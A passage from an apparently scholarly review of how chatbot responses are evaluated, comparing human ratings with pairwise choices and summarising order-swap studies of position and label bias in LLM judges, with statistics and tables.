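The last column matters most for pairwise comparison. If both revisions fixed the problem, a judge may have good reason to prefer the one made without the complaint, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked only at cases where only the revision made with the complaint had fixed it. For the large model's revisions of real responses, the judge chose the revision that fixed the problem 34% of the time and the one that didn't 63% of the time, with a few ties.

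They suggest two reasons. Without a complaint, a model is more likely to polish the tone, structure or formatting, and the judge seems to favor that polish. Also, a model that can't find an error when revising often can't find it when judging either. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions, it chose the fixed version in 88% of the cases where it had itself been able to fix the error without help, and in 72% of the cases where it had needed the complaint.

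### What the judge's failures say about pairs

Position bias can't explain the 34% result, in which the judge chose the unfixed revision almost twice as often as the fixed one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues put the two revisions in random order, so a judge that favoured the first would pick each kind about equally often. Position bias could therefore pull a good judge's result towards an even split, and it may partly explain the small model's 54%.

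A bigger worry is whether the revisions labeled as fixed were correctly labeled. Gemini 3.1 Pro assigned those labels too. Human annotators agreed with it well on planted errors (kappa 0.81) but much less on real complaints (kappa 0.24). Kappa can be low when one answer is much more common than the other, so the raw agreement may have been better than 0.24 implies. Still, the 215 and 274 real cases are those in which Gemini labeled one revision fixed and the other not. If many of its labels were wrong, many of these cases had no clear winner, or the wrong one, and the pairwise judge was right more often than the reported 34% and 54%. No human annotator checked the pairwise verdicts, because the responses were too long and their subjects too varied. I would put more weight on the planted errors, where the judge still missed the only fixed revision in 45% of cases when the large model wrote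 the revisions.

That is a serious failure, but pairwise comparison may not be the cause. The pairwise judge received two revisions without the complaint, while the judge that decided whether a problem was fixed received one revision and the complaint. Either difference could explain why the pairwise judge did worse, but the evidence points mostly to the missing complaint.

First, Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with a reward model that scored each response separately. The responses written with the complaint got the higher score 19% of the time when the model wasn't given the complaint and 48% when it was. Second, the GPT-4 judge that Shi and colleagues used read two responses together both with and without a checklist of the user's wishes, and its choices moved towards those wishes when it had the checklist. Third, when the pairwise judge in the 2026 study compared an original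 response with a copy that differed only by a planted error, it chose the original about 97–99% of the time. It had trouble only after a model had rewritten both responses, which introduced many other differences.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues could have tested this directly by giving the pairwise judge the complaint, or by asking a judge to score single revisions without it. For now, their results are a good reason to tell a judge what the user objected to. They fit Wang and colleagues' proposal to judge responses by named principles better than they fit the proposal to judge responses one at a time.

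### When a website asks people to compare

Some users do compare responses, because a website asks them to. On Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, a visitor can describe a website they want, and two anonymous models each build it. The visitor tries both and votes for the better one. Each vote therefore compares two websites directly, unlike the forum votes that the WorldPM team paired up afterwards. Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, collected 6,858 of these votes from July 2026. The websites include games, simulations, shop fronts and data analysis tools.

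Voters took some care, voting a median of 188 seconds after the models finished. But Chi and colleagues kept only votes cast between one and ten minutes after the models finished, and they removed ties and pairs of websites with almost identical code. The data therefore don't show how many visitors left without voting, voted at a glance or couldn't choose. They do show that people will make thousands of fairly careful comparisons unpaid when a site makes it easy. This counts against the idea that comparing is unnatural in the sense that people resist it. It doesn't affect the claim that people rarely compare unprompted, since Arena produced both websites and then asked visitors to choose.

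Chi and colleagues collected unprompted comments from another part of the same site, where a visitor works with a single agent over many messages. They looked at 67 conversations in which people were making games. A language model turned complaints into requirements and marked them as broken in the version the user was complaining about. For example, a complaint that the player fell through platforms became the requirement that the player must be able to stand on platforms. Human annotators checked the results. The 323 broken requirements are each a yes/no judgment of one named quality in one version of a game, which is very close to the format Wang and colleagues recommend.

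Arena asks visitors to vote even when they have nothing to say, so a vote can record a slight preference between two good websites, but not the reason for it. People explain the reason in complaints, but they only write one when something bothers them enough. Shi and colleagues found signs of dissatisfaction in about two and a half times as many WildChat conversations as signs of satisfaction, and most conversations had neither. Silence in such data is hard to interpret. For their 89 working requirements, Chi and colleagues counted a fault as fixed if the user either confirmed the fix or never mentioned the fault again. Some of the users who never mentioned it again may have given up, so a human check was needed there too.

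Whether a developer should collect votes or complaints depends on what they want to know. Chi and colleagues point out that a program can meet all its requirements and still be less pleasant to use than a rival, and that a program can look better than its rival and not work. A developer would need complaints to find out that the player falls through the floor in the prettier of two games, and votes to find out which game is more fun.

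## Experiments in which people rate one response or choose between two

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested whether comparing responses changes what people prefer. They collected ratings and choices for the same 500 pairs of short responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot model.

The researchers hired 26 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Thirteen workers saw one response at a time and rated it from 1 to 7. The other thirteen saw two responses to the same instruction and chose the better one or called them equal. Both groups had the same guidelines, which told them to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness and to use their own judgment. Four people judged each item, for a total of 4,000 ratings and 2,000 choices. To compare the formats, the researchers combined the judgments of three of the four people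 and turned each pair of ratings into a verdict. For example, a response with a 5 beat one with a 4, and two responses with a 5 tied.

### How often ratings and choices disagreed

| Result | Share of the 500 pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats gave the same verdict | 40.6% |
| One format gave a winner and the other a tie | 45.0% |
| The formats gave opposite winners | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues count the last two rows as inconsistent, which gives their headline figure of about 60%. Only one pair in seven was reversed, meaning that people preferred one response when they rated and the other when they chose. GPT-3.5-Turbo, which judged a much larger set of pairs in both formats, was inconsistent on 58%.

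Most of the disagreement involves ties, which occurred on 40.8% of the pairs with ratings and 30.9% with choices. To record a tie, people choosing between two responses had to pick an option labelled "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)". Ratings can tie without anyone deciding that the responses are equal, and they often will when about 80% of responses score above 4. Rounding may have created more ties. In another analysis, the researchers averaged three people's ratings and rounded to the nearest whole number. If they did the same here, averages of 4.7 and 5.3 would both have become 5.

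When both formats gave a winner, the winner was the same for 66% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Whether 66% is low depends on how often two groups using the same format would agree. Bansal and colleagues had no second group of choosers, but they compared the fourth chooser with the majority of the other three. Agreement was 62.7%, counting a pair as half an agreement when only one side called a tie. If we score the ratings against the choices by the same rule, they agree 63.1% of the time. By this measure, people using different formats disagreed about as much as people using the same one.

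That comparison isn't quite fair, because one person's choice is noisier than the combined view of three people. Two groups of three choosers would probably have agreed more than 62.7% of the time, so the format may have had some effect, but the 60% figure greatly exaggerates it.

The two formats also tended to disagree on pairs with closer ratings, where chance can more easily change which response wins. The average gap in ratings was 1.58 points when both formats picked the same winner and 1.28 when they picked opposite winners.

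### Rating two responses side by side

The main experiment changed two things at once, because choosers gave a different kind of answer from raters and also saw a second response. In a follow-up, Bansal and colleagues changed only what the annotators saw, showing them two responses together and having them rate each from 1 to 7. They then compared these ratings with the original ratings of single responses. The two sets of ratings led to inconsistent verdicts on 58% of 500 pairs.

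Bansal and colleagues conclude that people attend to different qualities when they see responses together. If so, switching from choices to ratings would make little difference as long as both responses were on the screen. But they don't say whether people or a language model gave the new ratings, or how often a second set of separate ratings would have disagreed with the first. The two sets could have disagreed often, since one person's rating differed from the average of three others by about a point on the seven-point scale.

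### What raters and choosers noticed

For 50 of the instructions, the researchers asked annotators to explain their judgments. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people, using the word "peeling" and naming each person only once. Neither response contained a blank. The first asked which person was better at peeling oranges. The second told a longer story in which the two share the juice, and then revealed the answer.

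The raters gave the first response 4, 4 and 5, and the second 2, 1 and 2. They mostly explained their ratings by listing broken rules. But two of the three people who chose between the two responses preferred the second, one because it turned the task into a riddle while the first was "kind of boring in comparison".

The raters seem to have checked each response against the instruction, while two of the choosers, seeing that both responses had failed, picked the one they found clearer or more fun. The ratings would be more useful to a developer who wanted a model to follow instructions. But the example doesn't fit the general pattern in Bansal and colleagues' abstract, that people rate denser responses higher and favour accuracy when they choose. The researchers say the choosers here liked the second response for its density and the raters penalised it for the same reason. The few examples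 are hand-picked and conflict with each other, so we can't say which qualities each format favours.

When both responses were decent, people who rated a single response mostly explained why it was good, while people who chose between two described how they differed. When a question had a short factual answer and one response got it wrong, both groups pointed out the error, and the ratings agreed with the choices.

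### Why a feature can matter more side by side

Psychologists call it joint evaluation when people see several options together and separate evaluation when they see one at a time. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) proposed that some features are hard to judge without a comparison. People mostly ignore such features when they see one option, but give them more weight when they see two.

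One of his experiments asked 112 students to imagine hiring a programmer to work in a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Some students saw both candidates and others saw only one, but all of them said what salary they would pay. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the averages:

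| | 70 programs, grade 3.0 | 10 programs, grade 4.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Students who saw both candidates | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| Students who saw one candidate | $26,800 | $32,700 |

The students knew that 4.9 was an excellent grade, but they couldn't tell whether 70 programs in a language they had never heard of was a lot, so those who saw only one candidate relied on the grade. Those who saw both could tell that one candidate had seven times as much experience, and offered that candidate more.

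The same could happen with chatbot responses. Suppose someone asks about the side effects of a drug, and one answer lists three while another lists eight. A reader who sees only the first may think it is complete and give it the top rating for its friendly tone. A reader who sees both would easily notice that the first leaves out side effects. Comparing helps here because completeness matters, but it would make the reader's judgment worse if the obvious difference were only in formatting.

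Hsee also removed the effect in another experiment, in which 202 students priced CD players. One player had better sound, given as a distortion percentage that few people understand, and the other held more discs. Students who saw both players offered more for the one with better sound ($228 against $204). Among students who saw only one, those who saw the player that held more discs offered more ($256 against $212). Other students also learned the best and worst distortion figures on the market, and they offered more for the better sound whether they saw one player or both. This suggests that raters who know what good and bad responses look like will give ratings closer to the choices they would make between two responses.

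Hsee and colleagues note that even in separate evaluation, a person who judges options one after another may remember the earlier ones and compare. For example, a paid annotator who has just read ten brilliant answers may be harsh on the eleventh. The order in which annotators see single responses could therefore still affect the scores.

### Which view is closer to the user's

A labeller in a pairwise task sees two responses, while a chatbot user usually gets one. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, argue that people who compare options side by side overestimate how much the difference will matter when they later experience only one. They asked 249 students to imagine selling a book of their own poems and to rate how happy they would be from 1 to 9. Students who considered several sales figures together predicted 3.3 for 80 copies, 6.3 for 160 and 8.5 for 240. Students who considered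 only one figure predicted 7.1, 7.6 and 7.9 for the same sales. Both groups predicted a large difference between selling no copies and selling 80.

If chatbot users are like the participants in these experiments, a labeller might strongly prefer the slightly more polished of two good answers when a user would have been equally happy with either. People would still rate an answer that works above one that doesn't, whether they saw the two together or separately.

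The evidence for this theory is mixed, however. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated two of the experiments with 824 participants. They reproduced the poetry result but not the result of the other experiment, in which people predicted how they would feel after handling lists of pleasant or unpleasant words.

Judging something alone is also not always more sensible than comparing. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one of two sets of dishes valued a set of 24 intact pieces more than a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) repeated these experiments and described the replication as mostly successful in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations*.

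Weaver and Garcia offer a related explanation in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*. They found that people average the parts of something when they see it alone but add them up when they compare it with something else. Adding a mildly impressive job to a strong CV can therefore make the CV look worse when it is seen alone. If readers treat text the same way, adding a few ordinary points to an excellent answer would lower its rating but help it win a comparison. This could be one reason longer answers do well in pairs, although in Bansal and colleagues' data the chosen and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words. Because those responses were short, the experiment provides little evidence about essays or long technical answers.

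### Whether people choose what helps them

One independent way to check choices and ratings is to see whether a response helps a person do something. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested choices this way in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, using 300 arithmetic and trivia questions. For each question, language models wrote two plans that explained the steps without giving away the answer.

The experiment had 126 users and worked as follows:

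1. A user read a question and both plans, in random order, and picked the plan that seemed more likely to help them answer quickly and accurately. They could also declare a tie.
2. The website gave them one of the two plans at random, whichever they had picked.
3. They followed it one step at a time, with a calculator or a web search tool and a limit of 180 seconds.

This produced 5,584 choices and 4,388 attempts. The researchers scored each plan by how often people got the answer right on the first try and how long they took. They used item response theory to adjust the scores for each user's skill. This method from educational testing separates a question's difficulty from the ability of the person answering it.

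The plan most users preferred was the more helpful one for 52.0% of the arithmetic questions and 55.7% of the trivia questions, compared with 50% for guessing. People were no better at predicting what would help them personally, since they did about as well with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had picked.

Some of this failure may come from how the researchers measured helpfulness. Each plan averaged only about seven attempts, so they will sometimes have labelled the wrong plan as more helpful, which pulls every result towards 50%. Helpfulness was still partly predictable, since on the trivia questions the plan that worked better for an AI agent was also the better one for people 62.7% of the time.

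Users preferred shorter plans and, for trivia, plans that repeated words from the question. In one case they had to find a notable work by the film director Andrew Stanton. One plan was to look for his "major films" and the other was to look for his "biggest box office hit". Users preferred the second, but everyone who followed the first got the answer, compared with two thirds of those who followed the second. Several of those users had typed that phrase into the search tool and landed on the page for *John Carter*, a problem that is hard to foresee by reading the plan.

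Nobody in this experiment rated a plan by itself, so the result doesn't show that ratings would have worked better. Someone who saw only the "box office" plan might have found it just as appealing. The result is a reason to be cautious about any judgment people make of a response before using it, whether they rate it alone or compare it with another.

An earlier study at the University of Maryland, *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024), did include both formats. Its 45 students learned difficult English words using flashcards and mnemonics from a language model. For example, "benevolent" sounds like "benefit", and a boss who gives employees benefits is kind. Students who got a word wrong saw one of two mnemonics for it and rated it from 1 to 5. Students who got it right saw both and chose the one they thought would help more. The app also counted how many turns students needed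 to learn a word with each mnemonic.

| Comparison | Same winner | Pairs of mnemonics |
|---|---|---|
| Choices and ratings | 67.5% | 80 |
| Ratings and actual learning | 50.7% | 73 |
| Choices and actual learning | 40.7% | 59 |

These figures leave out ties. Ratings predicted learning better than choices did, but we shouldn't make much of the difference. With 59 pairs, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so even the 40.7% is compatible with chance. The two groups also differed in more than format. The raters had just failed to remember a word and the choosers had just succeeded, which might affect how well each group could judge what helps a struggling student. The safest conclusion is that neither format predicted learning well. For individual students, the correlation between a rating and the number of turns needed was only −0.06.

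### The case for comparing

The theory behind pairwise comparison goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who published his law of comparative judgment in 1927. Thurstone assumed that a person's impression of something varies from one occasion to the next around a stable average. When people compare A and B, they choose whichever makes the better impression at that moment. The chance of choosing A is

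P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B))

Here μ_A and μ_B are the average impressions, σ_A and σ_B measure how much the impressions vary, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution. The curve looks much like the Bradley–Terry curve.

Comparing can be more accurate because of the term with ρ, the correlation between the two impressions. ρ is positive when something pushes both impressions in the same direction, such as a strict reader or a bad mood. Suppose A is better by 1 and both impressions have a standard deviation of 1. If different people judge the two responses, ρ is zero and A makes the better impression 76% of the time. If one person judges both and ρ is 0.5, this rises to 84%, because the variation that the two impressions share cancels out.

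This advantage depends on the assumption in Thurstone's formula that an option makes the same average impression whatever is next to it. Hsee's experiments call that assumption into question. People valued the programmer with 70 KY programs at $26,800 alone and $33,200 beside a rival, so comparing options may reduce noise but also change what people are judging.

Ratings also have practical problems. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, the 2020 dialogue study, examined 3,608 conversations between Amazon Alexa customers and a chatbot. At the end of each one, the chatbot asked customers how likely they were to talk to it again, from 1 to 5, and 44% of the conversations received a 5. An expert read 50 of those and gave 27 a lower score. Amazon's team had found that users could clearly rank conversations they had scored equally.

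The researchers also compared the customers' scores with experts' choices between pairs of conversations. The experts disagreed with the scores on about a third of the pairs. They disagreed on 45% of pairs whose scores differed by one point and 16% of pairs whose scores differed by four. This fits the idea that a one-point difference is mostly noise. But the customers and the experts also had different information. The question was whether the customer would come back, and the customer may know that better than an expert who reads the conversation afterwards.

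The best evidence on agreement is still the experiment with paintings, in which the same experts agreed more closely when choosing than when scoring. Bansal and colleagues measured agreement as an average difference in points for ratings but as a percentage for choices, so we can't tell which format was more reliable. They also don't report how long the two tasks took.

### Whether people favour one position

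Wang and colleagues' second objection to pairs is position bias. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, people chose the first response for 32.0% of pairs and the second for 37.1%. A gap at least this large would occur about one time in six even if position made no difference and the responses were equally good on average. The second responses may also have been slightly better. In comparisons based on separate ratings, which position on the screen could not have affected, they won 30.0% of the time and the first responses won 29.1%.

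This is weak evidence either way, because Bansal and colleagues swapped the order only for GPT-3.5-Turbo, not for people. The studies of plans and mnemonics shuffled the order but didn't measure position bias. These experiments therefore give no good reason to think human labellers have a strong position bias, but they can't rule out a modest one.

### Whether the formats measure different things

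Excluding ties, ratings and choices gave the same winner for 66% of the chatbot pairs and 67.5% of the mnemonic pairs. Noise alone could produce these numbers, even if both formats measure the same quality. For example, if each format identifies the better response 78% of the time, with independent errors, both will be right on 61% of pairs and both wrong on 5%, so they will agree on 66%.

Hsee's experiments are stronger evidence for a real difference, because the average preference reversed between randomly assigned groups in the direction the theory predicted. A similar experiment with chatbot responses would use pairs in which one response is better on something hard to judge when seen alone, such as completeness, and the other is better on something easy to judge, such as tone. If the first kind of response won most comparisons but the second kind got higher average ratings, noise would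 be an unlikely explanation.

For now, the most plausible view is that ratings and choices largely measure the same thing when one response is clearly better, but that people may weigh qualities differently in the two formats when the responses are close. Choices are probably better for separating two good answers, while ratings are better for deciding whether an answer is good enough, since the preferred answer in a pair can still be bad.

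The psychology research also gives some support to Wang and colleagues' yes/no questions. Hsee and colleagues point out that people can often judge a feature without a comparison if it is either present or absent, such as whether a job applicant has an accounting licence. "Does the response answer in French?" is that kind of question. "Is the response clear?" is closer to asking whether 70 programs is a lot, and a person may need to see another response to answer it.

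## Order-swap tests of LLM judges

Researchers can test a language model for position bias much more directly than they can test people, because each call to the model starts without any memory of the last one. It's hard to ask a person to judge the same pair of responses twice, because they may remember their first answer.

### The test on one pair

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, illustrate the order swap with a question that asks for the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100. (They are a different team from the Shi and colleagues who made WildFeedback.) One answer is just "5050". The other gives the formula and arrives at the same number. The test has three steps:

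1. The judge sees the question, with the short answer first and the worked answer second. It replies A if the first answer is better and B if the second is.
2. In a separate call, the judge sees the same prompt with the two answers exchanged.
3. The researchers translate the letters back into answers and compare the two verdicts.

There are four possible outcomes:

| Short answer shown first | Worked answer shown first | Meaning |
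|---|---|---|
| A | B | Prefers the short answer in both orders |
| B | A | Prefers the worked answer in both orders |
| A | A | Prefers whichever answer comes first |
| B | B | Prefers whichever answer comes second |

Swapping the order of the answers also swaps their letters, so a judge that replies A both times has chosen a different answer each time. To choose the same answer twice, a judge that first replies A must reply B after the swap.

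Some tests also let the judge declare a tie. A tie in both orders counts as consistent. If the judge declares a tie in one order and picks the answer shown first in the other, Shi and colleagues count the pair as leaning towards the first position.

### Three measures

A judge that picked every winner by coin toss would give the same verdict in both orders for about 50% of pairs, so a position consistency (the share of pairs with the same verdict in both orders) of 60% is a poor result.

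Consistency doesn't show which position the judge favours. For that, Shi and colleagues use preference fairness. Let F be the number of pairs on which the judge leaned towards the first position and S the number on which it leaned towards the second. Their formula starts from

S × S/(S + F) − F × F/(S + F)

This looks complicated but simplifies to S − F. They then rescale it so that a judge that always follows the second position gets 1 and a judge that always follows the first gets −1. With n pairs in total, this gives

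preference fairness = (S − F) / n

A fair judge has a preference fairness score of 0. If a judge is consistent on 80 of 100 pairs, leans towards the second position on 15 and the first on 5, its consistency is 0.80 and its preference fairness is 0.10.

The third measure, repetition stability, shows how much of the inconsistency is random. Language models usually pick their words partly by chance, so a judge can give different verdicts on the same prompt. If researchers run each order only once, they can't tell whether a changed verdict came from the swap or from chance. Shi and colleagues therefore ran a sample of prompts three times each, without changing the order, and recorded how often the judge gave its most common verdict. A judge that always repeats itself scores 1, but one that decided by coin toss would still average 0.75, because at least two of any three tosses match.

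We can use a judge's stability to estimate how much of its inconsistency is noise. GPT-4 had a stability of 0.97 on MT-Bench, so about 3% of its verdicts differed from its usual verdict on the same prompt. An order swap compares two verdicts, so random variation might make about 6% of pairs inconsistent. GPT-4 was inconsistent on 18% of pairs, and most of that is probably due to the order.

### The first tests, in 2023

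Zheng and colleagues made the test deliberately hard by using pairs of very similar answers. They had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 opening questions in MT-Bench twice, then gave each pair to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 was consistent on 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%. All three mostly favoured the first answer when they were inconsistent. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in this way on 75% of all pairs.

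Part of Claude-v1's bias came from the names in the prompt, which called the two answers "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". Renaming them raised Claude-v1's consistency to 56% but hardly changed GPT-4's. Adding a few example judgments to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%.

These results, which Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA cite, are good evidence that the bias existed in 2023. But they come from old models and unusually close pairs, so we can't infer from them how often a current judge would change its verdict on ordinary pairs.

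### Fifteen judges on two benchmarks

Shi and colleagues tested 15 judges on 22 tasks, using responses from about 40 models, and collected over 150,000 judgments. On eight tasks from MT-Bench, they compared each of 30 models with Vicuna-13B, an older open model, and judges had to pick a winner. On the other 14, from the software development benchmark DevBench, they compared ten models with a human baseline, and judges could declare a tie.

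These are the results for six of the judges. Positive fairness scores mean the judge leaned towards the second response, and negative scores mean it leaned towards the first.

| Judge | MT-Bench consistency | MT-Bench fairness | DevBench consistency | DevBench fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
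| GPT-4o | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.66 | −0.05 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

The worst result is Claude 3 Haiku's on DevBench. Its consistency of 0.23 and fairness score of 0.75 mean that it favored whichever response came second on about 76% of pairs and whichever came first on about 1%.

A judge's bias on one benchmark is a poor guide to its bias on another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely favoured either position on MT-Bench, but on DevBench nearly all its inconsistent verdicts favoured the second response. Gemini 1.0 Pro clearly favoured the second response on MT-Bench and slightly favoured the first on DevBench. Within a single benchmark, GPT-4o was more consistent than GPT-4 on coding tasks but less consistent on others.

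High consistency can also be an artefact of failed runs. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.92 for consistency on DevBench, the highest figure in the study, but it failed to give a usable verdict 96% of the time.

Four judges also picked the best of three responses. All were less consistent than when choosing between two, though a choice among three allows more ways to be inconsistent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's consistency fell from 0.82 to 0.67, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell from 0.70 to 0.34.

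The length of the question and responses had little effect on consistency. The judge, the task, and the quality gap between the responses mattered much more.

### Why close pairs flip more often

Shi and colleagues found that judges were most consistent when one model was much better than the other, and least consistent when the two were about equal. They measured this quality gap by how far each model's win rate against the baseline was from 50%, counting ties and inconsistent pairs as half a win.

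The relationship between consistency and the win-rate gap is partly built into this measure. If a judge is consistent on only 60% of a model's pairs, the model's win rate can't exceed 80% even if it wins all of those pairs, because the other 40% count as half a win each. Large gaps therefore can't occur when consistency is low. But a small gap doesn't require low consistency, since a judge could consistently prefer one model on half the questions and the other on the rest, so the low consistency found at small gaps is real evidence.

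A simple model explains why we should expect it. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, describe a judge's verdict on responses X and Y with two numbers. θ is how much better the judge finds X, whatever the order, and β is the pull of the first position (negative if the judge is drawn to the second). The log-odds that the judge picks X over Y are then

X shown first: 2θ + 2β

X shown second: 2θ − 2β

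If θ is larger than β in absolute value, both expressions have the same sign and the judge will usually pick the same response in both orders. If β is larger, the signs differ and the judge will usually pick the same position in both orders. So position bias can decide more verdicts when the responses are close, even if β stays the same.

Researchers need both orders because one order alone can't distinguish a preference for X from a preference for the first position. With both, we can add the two log-odds and divide by four to get θ, or subtract them and divide by four to get β.

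In this model, θ is the difference the judge perceives, which may not be the true difference. If one response contains a subtle mathematical error, the true difference is large, but a judge that can't find the error may see two equally good responses and choose based on position.

### Judges from 2025 and 2026

The largest swap test so far supports this. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges in March and April 2026. The judges included frontier models of the time, such as Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

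Sixteen of the judges compared pairs repeatedly in both orders. On MT-Bench, the median judge changed its verdict on 9% of pairs when the order changed. On JudgeBench, where only one response in each pair is objectively correct, the median was 17%. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 12.7% on MT-Bench to 38.0% on JudgeBench, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 7.7% to 25.3%. Both chose the correct response only about two thirds of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it about 96% of the time, and they changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

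Norman and colleagues also measured how far the first position's share of wins was from 50% on MT-Bench for all 21 judges. The difference was 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, an almost even split, and 0.083 for GPT-5.4, which means one position won about 58% of the time. The figures don't show which position it was. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest difference (0.002), while the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash had one of the largest (0.125). The small model Qwen 3 8B had the largest (0.192).

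Qwen 3 8B also had the highest repeatability of any judge in the study, at 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A judge that always picks the first response would score 1, so a developer who only reruns the same prompts could mistake a heavily biased judge for a reliable one.

The difference between GPT-4's 35% in 2023 and the 9% median is not enough to conclude that position bias has mostly gone away, because the two tests used different kinds of pairs. Zheng and colleagues used two answers from the same model, while Norman and colleagues used pairs that human experts had judged, mostly from different models. The choice of pairs matters, since GPT-4 was consistent on 65% of the pairs in the 2023 test and 82% of those that Shi and colleagues used.

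A benchmark that LechMazur (2026) announced in April is closer to the 2023 design. LLM judges compare two lightly edited versions of the same story, in both orders. Among pairs with a decisive choice, the median model changed its preference 45% of the time when the order was swapped. On average, the models picked the version shown first 63% of the time.

A judge choosing at random would change its preference half the time, so the 45% is not all bias. Stronger evidence of bias comes from the lean towards the first story and from GPT-5.4, which changed its preference on 66% of pairs. Random choice wouldn't usually produce a figure so far above 50%, but a strong pull towards one position would. This test used GPT-5.4 at its "high" setting, whereas Norman and colleagues had switched off its built-in reasoning. Extra reasoning evidently doesn't remove the bias on pairs this close.

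The two 2026 tests have compatible results. Good judges now rarely change their verdict when the order is swapped if they can detect a clear difference between the responses, but many still choose based on order when they can't. Neither test covers models released after spring 2026.

### Positions and labels

In most swap tests, the first response is always labeled A and the second B. Swapping the responses therefore changes both their position and their label, so the test can't show whether the judge is reacting to the position or the label.

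Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, separated the effects of label and position. They tested three models built for fast automated decisions: Jev, Clef Flash and Perplexity Decider. These models return a choice and a probability without writing any reasoning. For each of three tasks, the models judged 1,500 pairs in four versions: the original, one with the labels swapped, one with the positions swapped, and one with both swapped.

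The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the probability that a text was chosen. Negative numbers mean the model favoured the second position or label A.

| Task | Model | First position | Label B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funnier text | Jev | −2.3 | 3.9 |
| Funnier text | Clef Flash | 0.0 | −8.6 |
| Funnier text | Perplexity Decider | 4.6 | −1.5 |
| More helpful response | Jev | −2.3 | −1.6 |
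| More helpful response | Clef Flash | −0.1 | −4.7 |
| More helpful response | Perplexity Decider | −4.4 | −0.4 |
| Better summary | Jev | −6.1 | −0.5 |
| Better summary | Clef Flash | 0.0 | 8.2 |
| Better summary | Perplexity Decider | −0.4 | −1.4 |

An ordinary swap test would measure the first number minus the second. For Clef Flash on humour, it would find an advantage of 8.6 points for the first text, even though the whole difference came from the letter A and not from position. For Jev on helpfulness, the two effects nearly cancel, so the test would find a difference of only 0.7 points.

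A developer could fix a judge's preference for the letter A by renaming the responses, but that wouldn't help with a preference for whichever response comes first. The distinction matters mainly for choosing a remedy, because if the developer always uses the same labels, the verdicts are unreliable either way.

### Why GPT-4o-mini seems to lean both ways

Two 2026 studies appear to disagree about GPT-4o-mini. In the first, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared two responses to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. GPT-4o-mini mostly chose response A on 21 questions. If A and B were equally likely to win each question, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2.4% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini mostly chose A on 17 questions, which could easily happen by chance.

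Both judges also scored each response by itself 50 times, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average scores of the two responses to a question typically differed by 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Almost all the scores were high, averaging 9.3 for response A and 9.4 for response B, so the scale left little room to show a difference. Still, the pairs were clearly close, and we expect position bias to have the most influence on close pairs.

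Yagubyan interprets the 21 out of 29 as a bias towards the first response. The trouble is that the paper gives "A" two meanings. The results describe it as the response shown first, but the limitations say that A was GPT-4o-mini's own response and B was GPT-4o's. The method section adds that the order was random on each trial. There are three ways to read this:

- If A was always shown first, the judge may have preferred the first position or its own writing, and the data can't separate the two. Yagubyan mentions this possibility.
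- If the order was random and A means GPT-4o-mini's response, the result tells us which response the judge liked and nothing about position.
- If the order was random and A means the first position, a judge that cared about content would have switched between A and B as the order changed. But with randomness in its wording turned off, GPT-4o-mini departed from its usual letter in only 2.8% of trials. It would have to have ignored the content of nearly every response, which is hard to believe.

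So the 21 out of 29 is not good evidence of position bias. Yagubyan would need to report the verdicts separately for each order to show whether there is any.

The second study, by Zhang and colleagues, did use a proper swap. They sampled 1,000 pairs of summaries from SummEval, a collection of human-rated news summaries by 16 systems. Three LLM judges received the article and both summaries, in both orders, and replied with a single letter for the better summary or a tie.

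| Judge | Verdict depended on order | First summary both times | Second summary both times | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |

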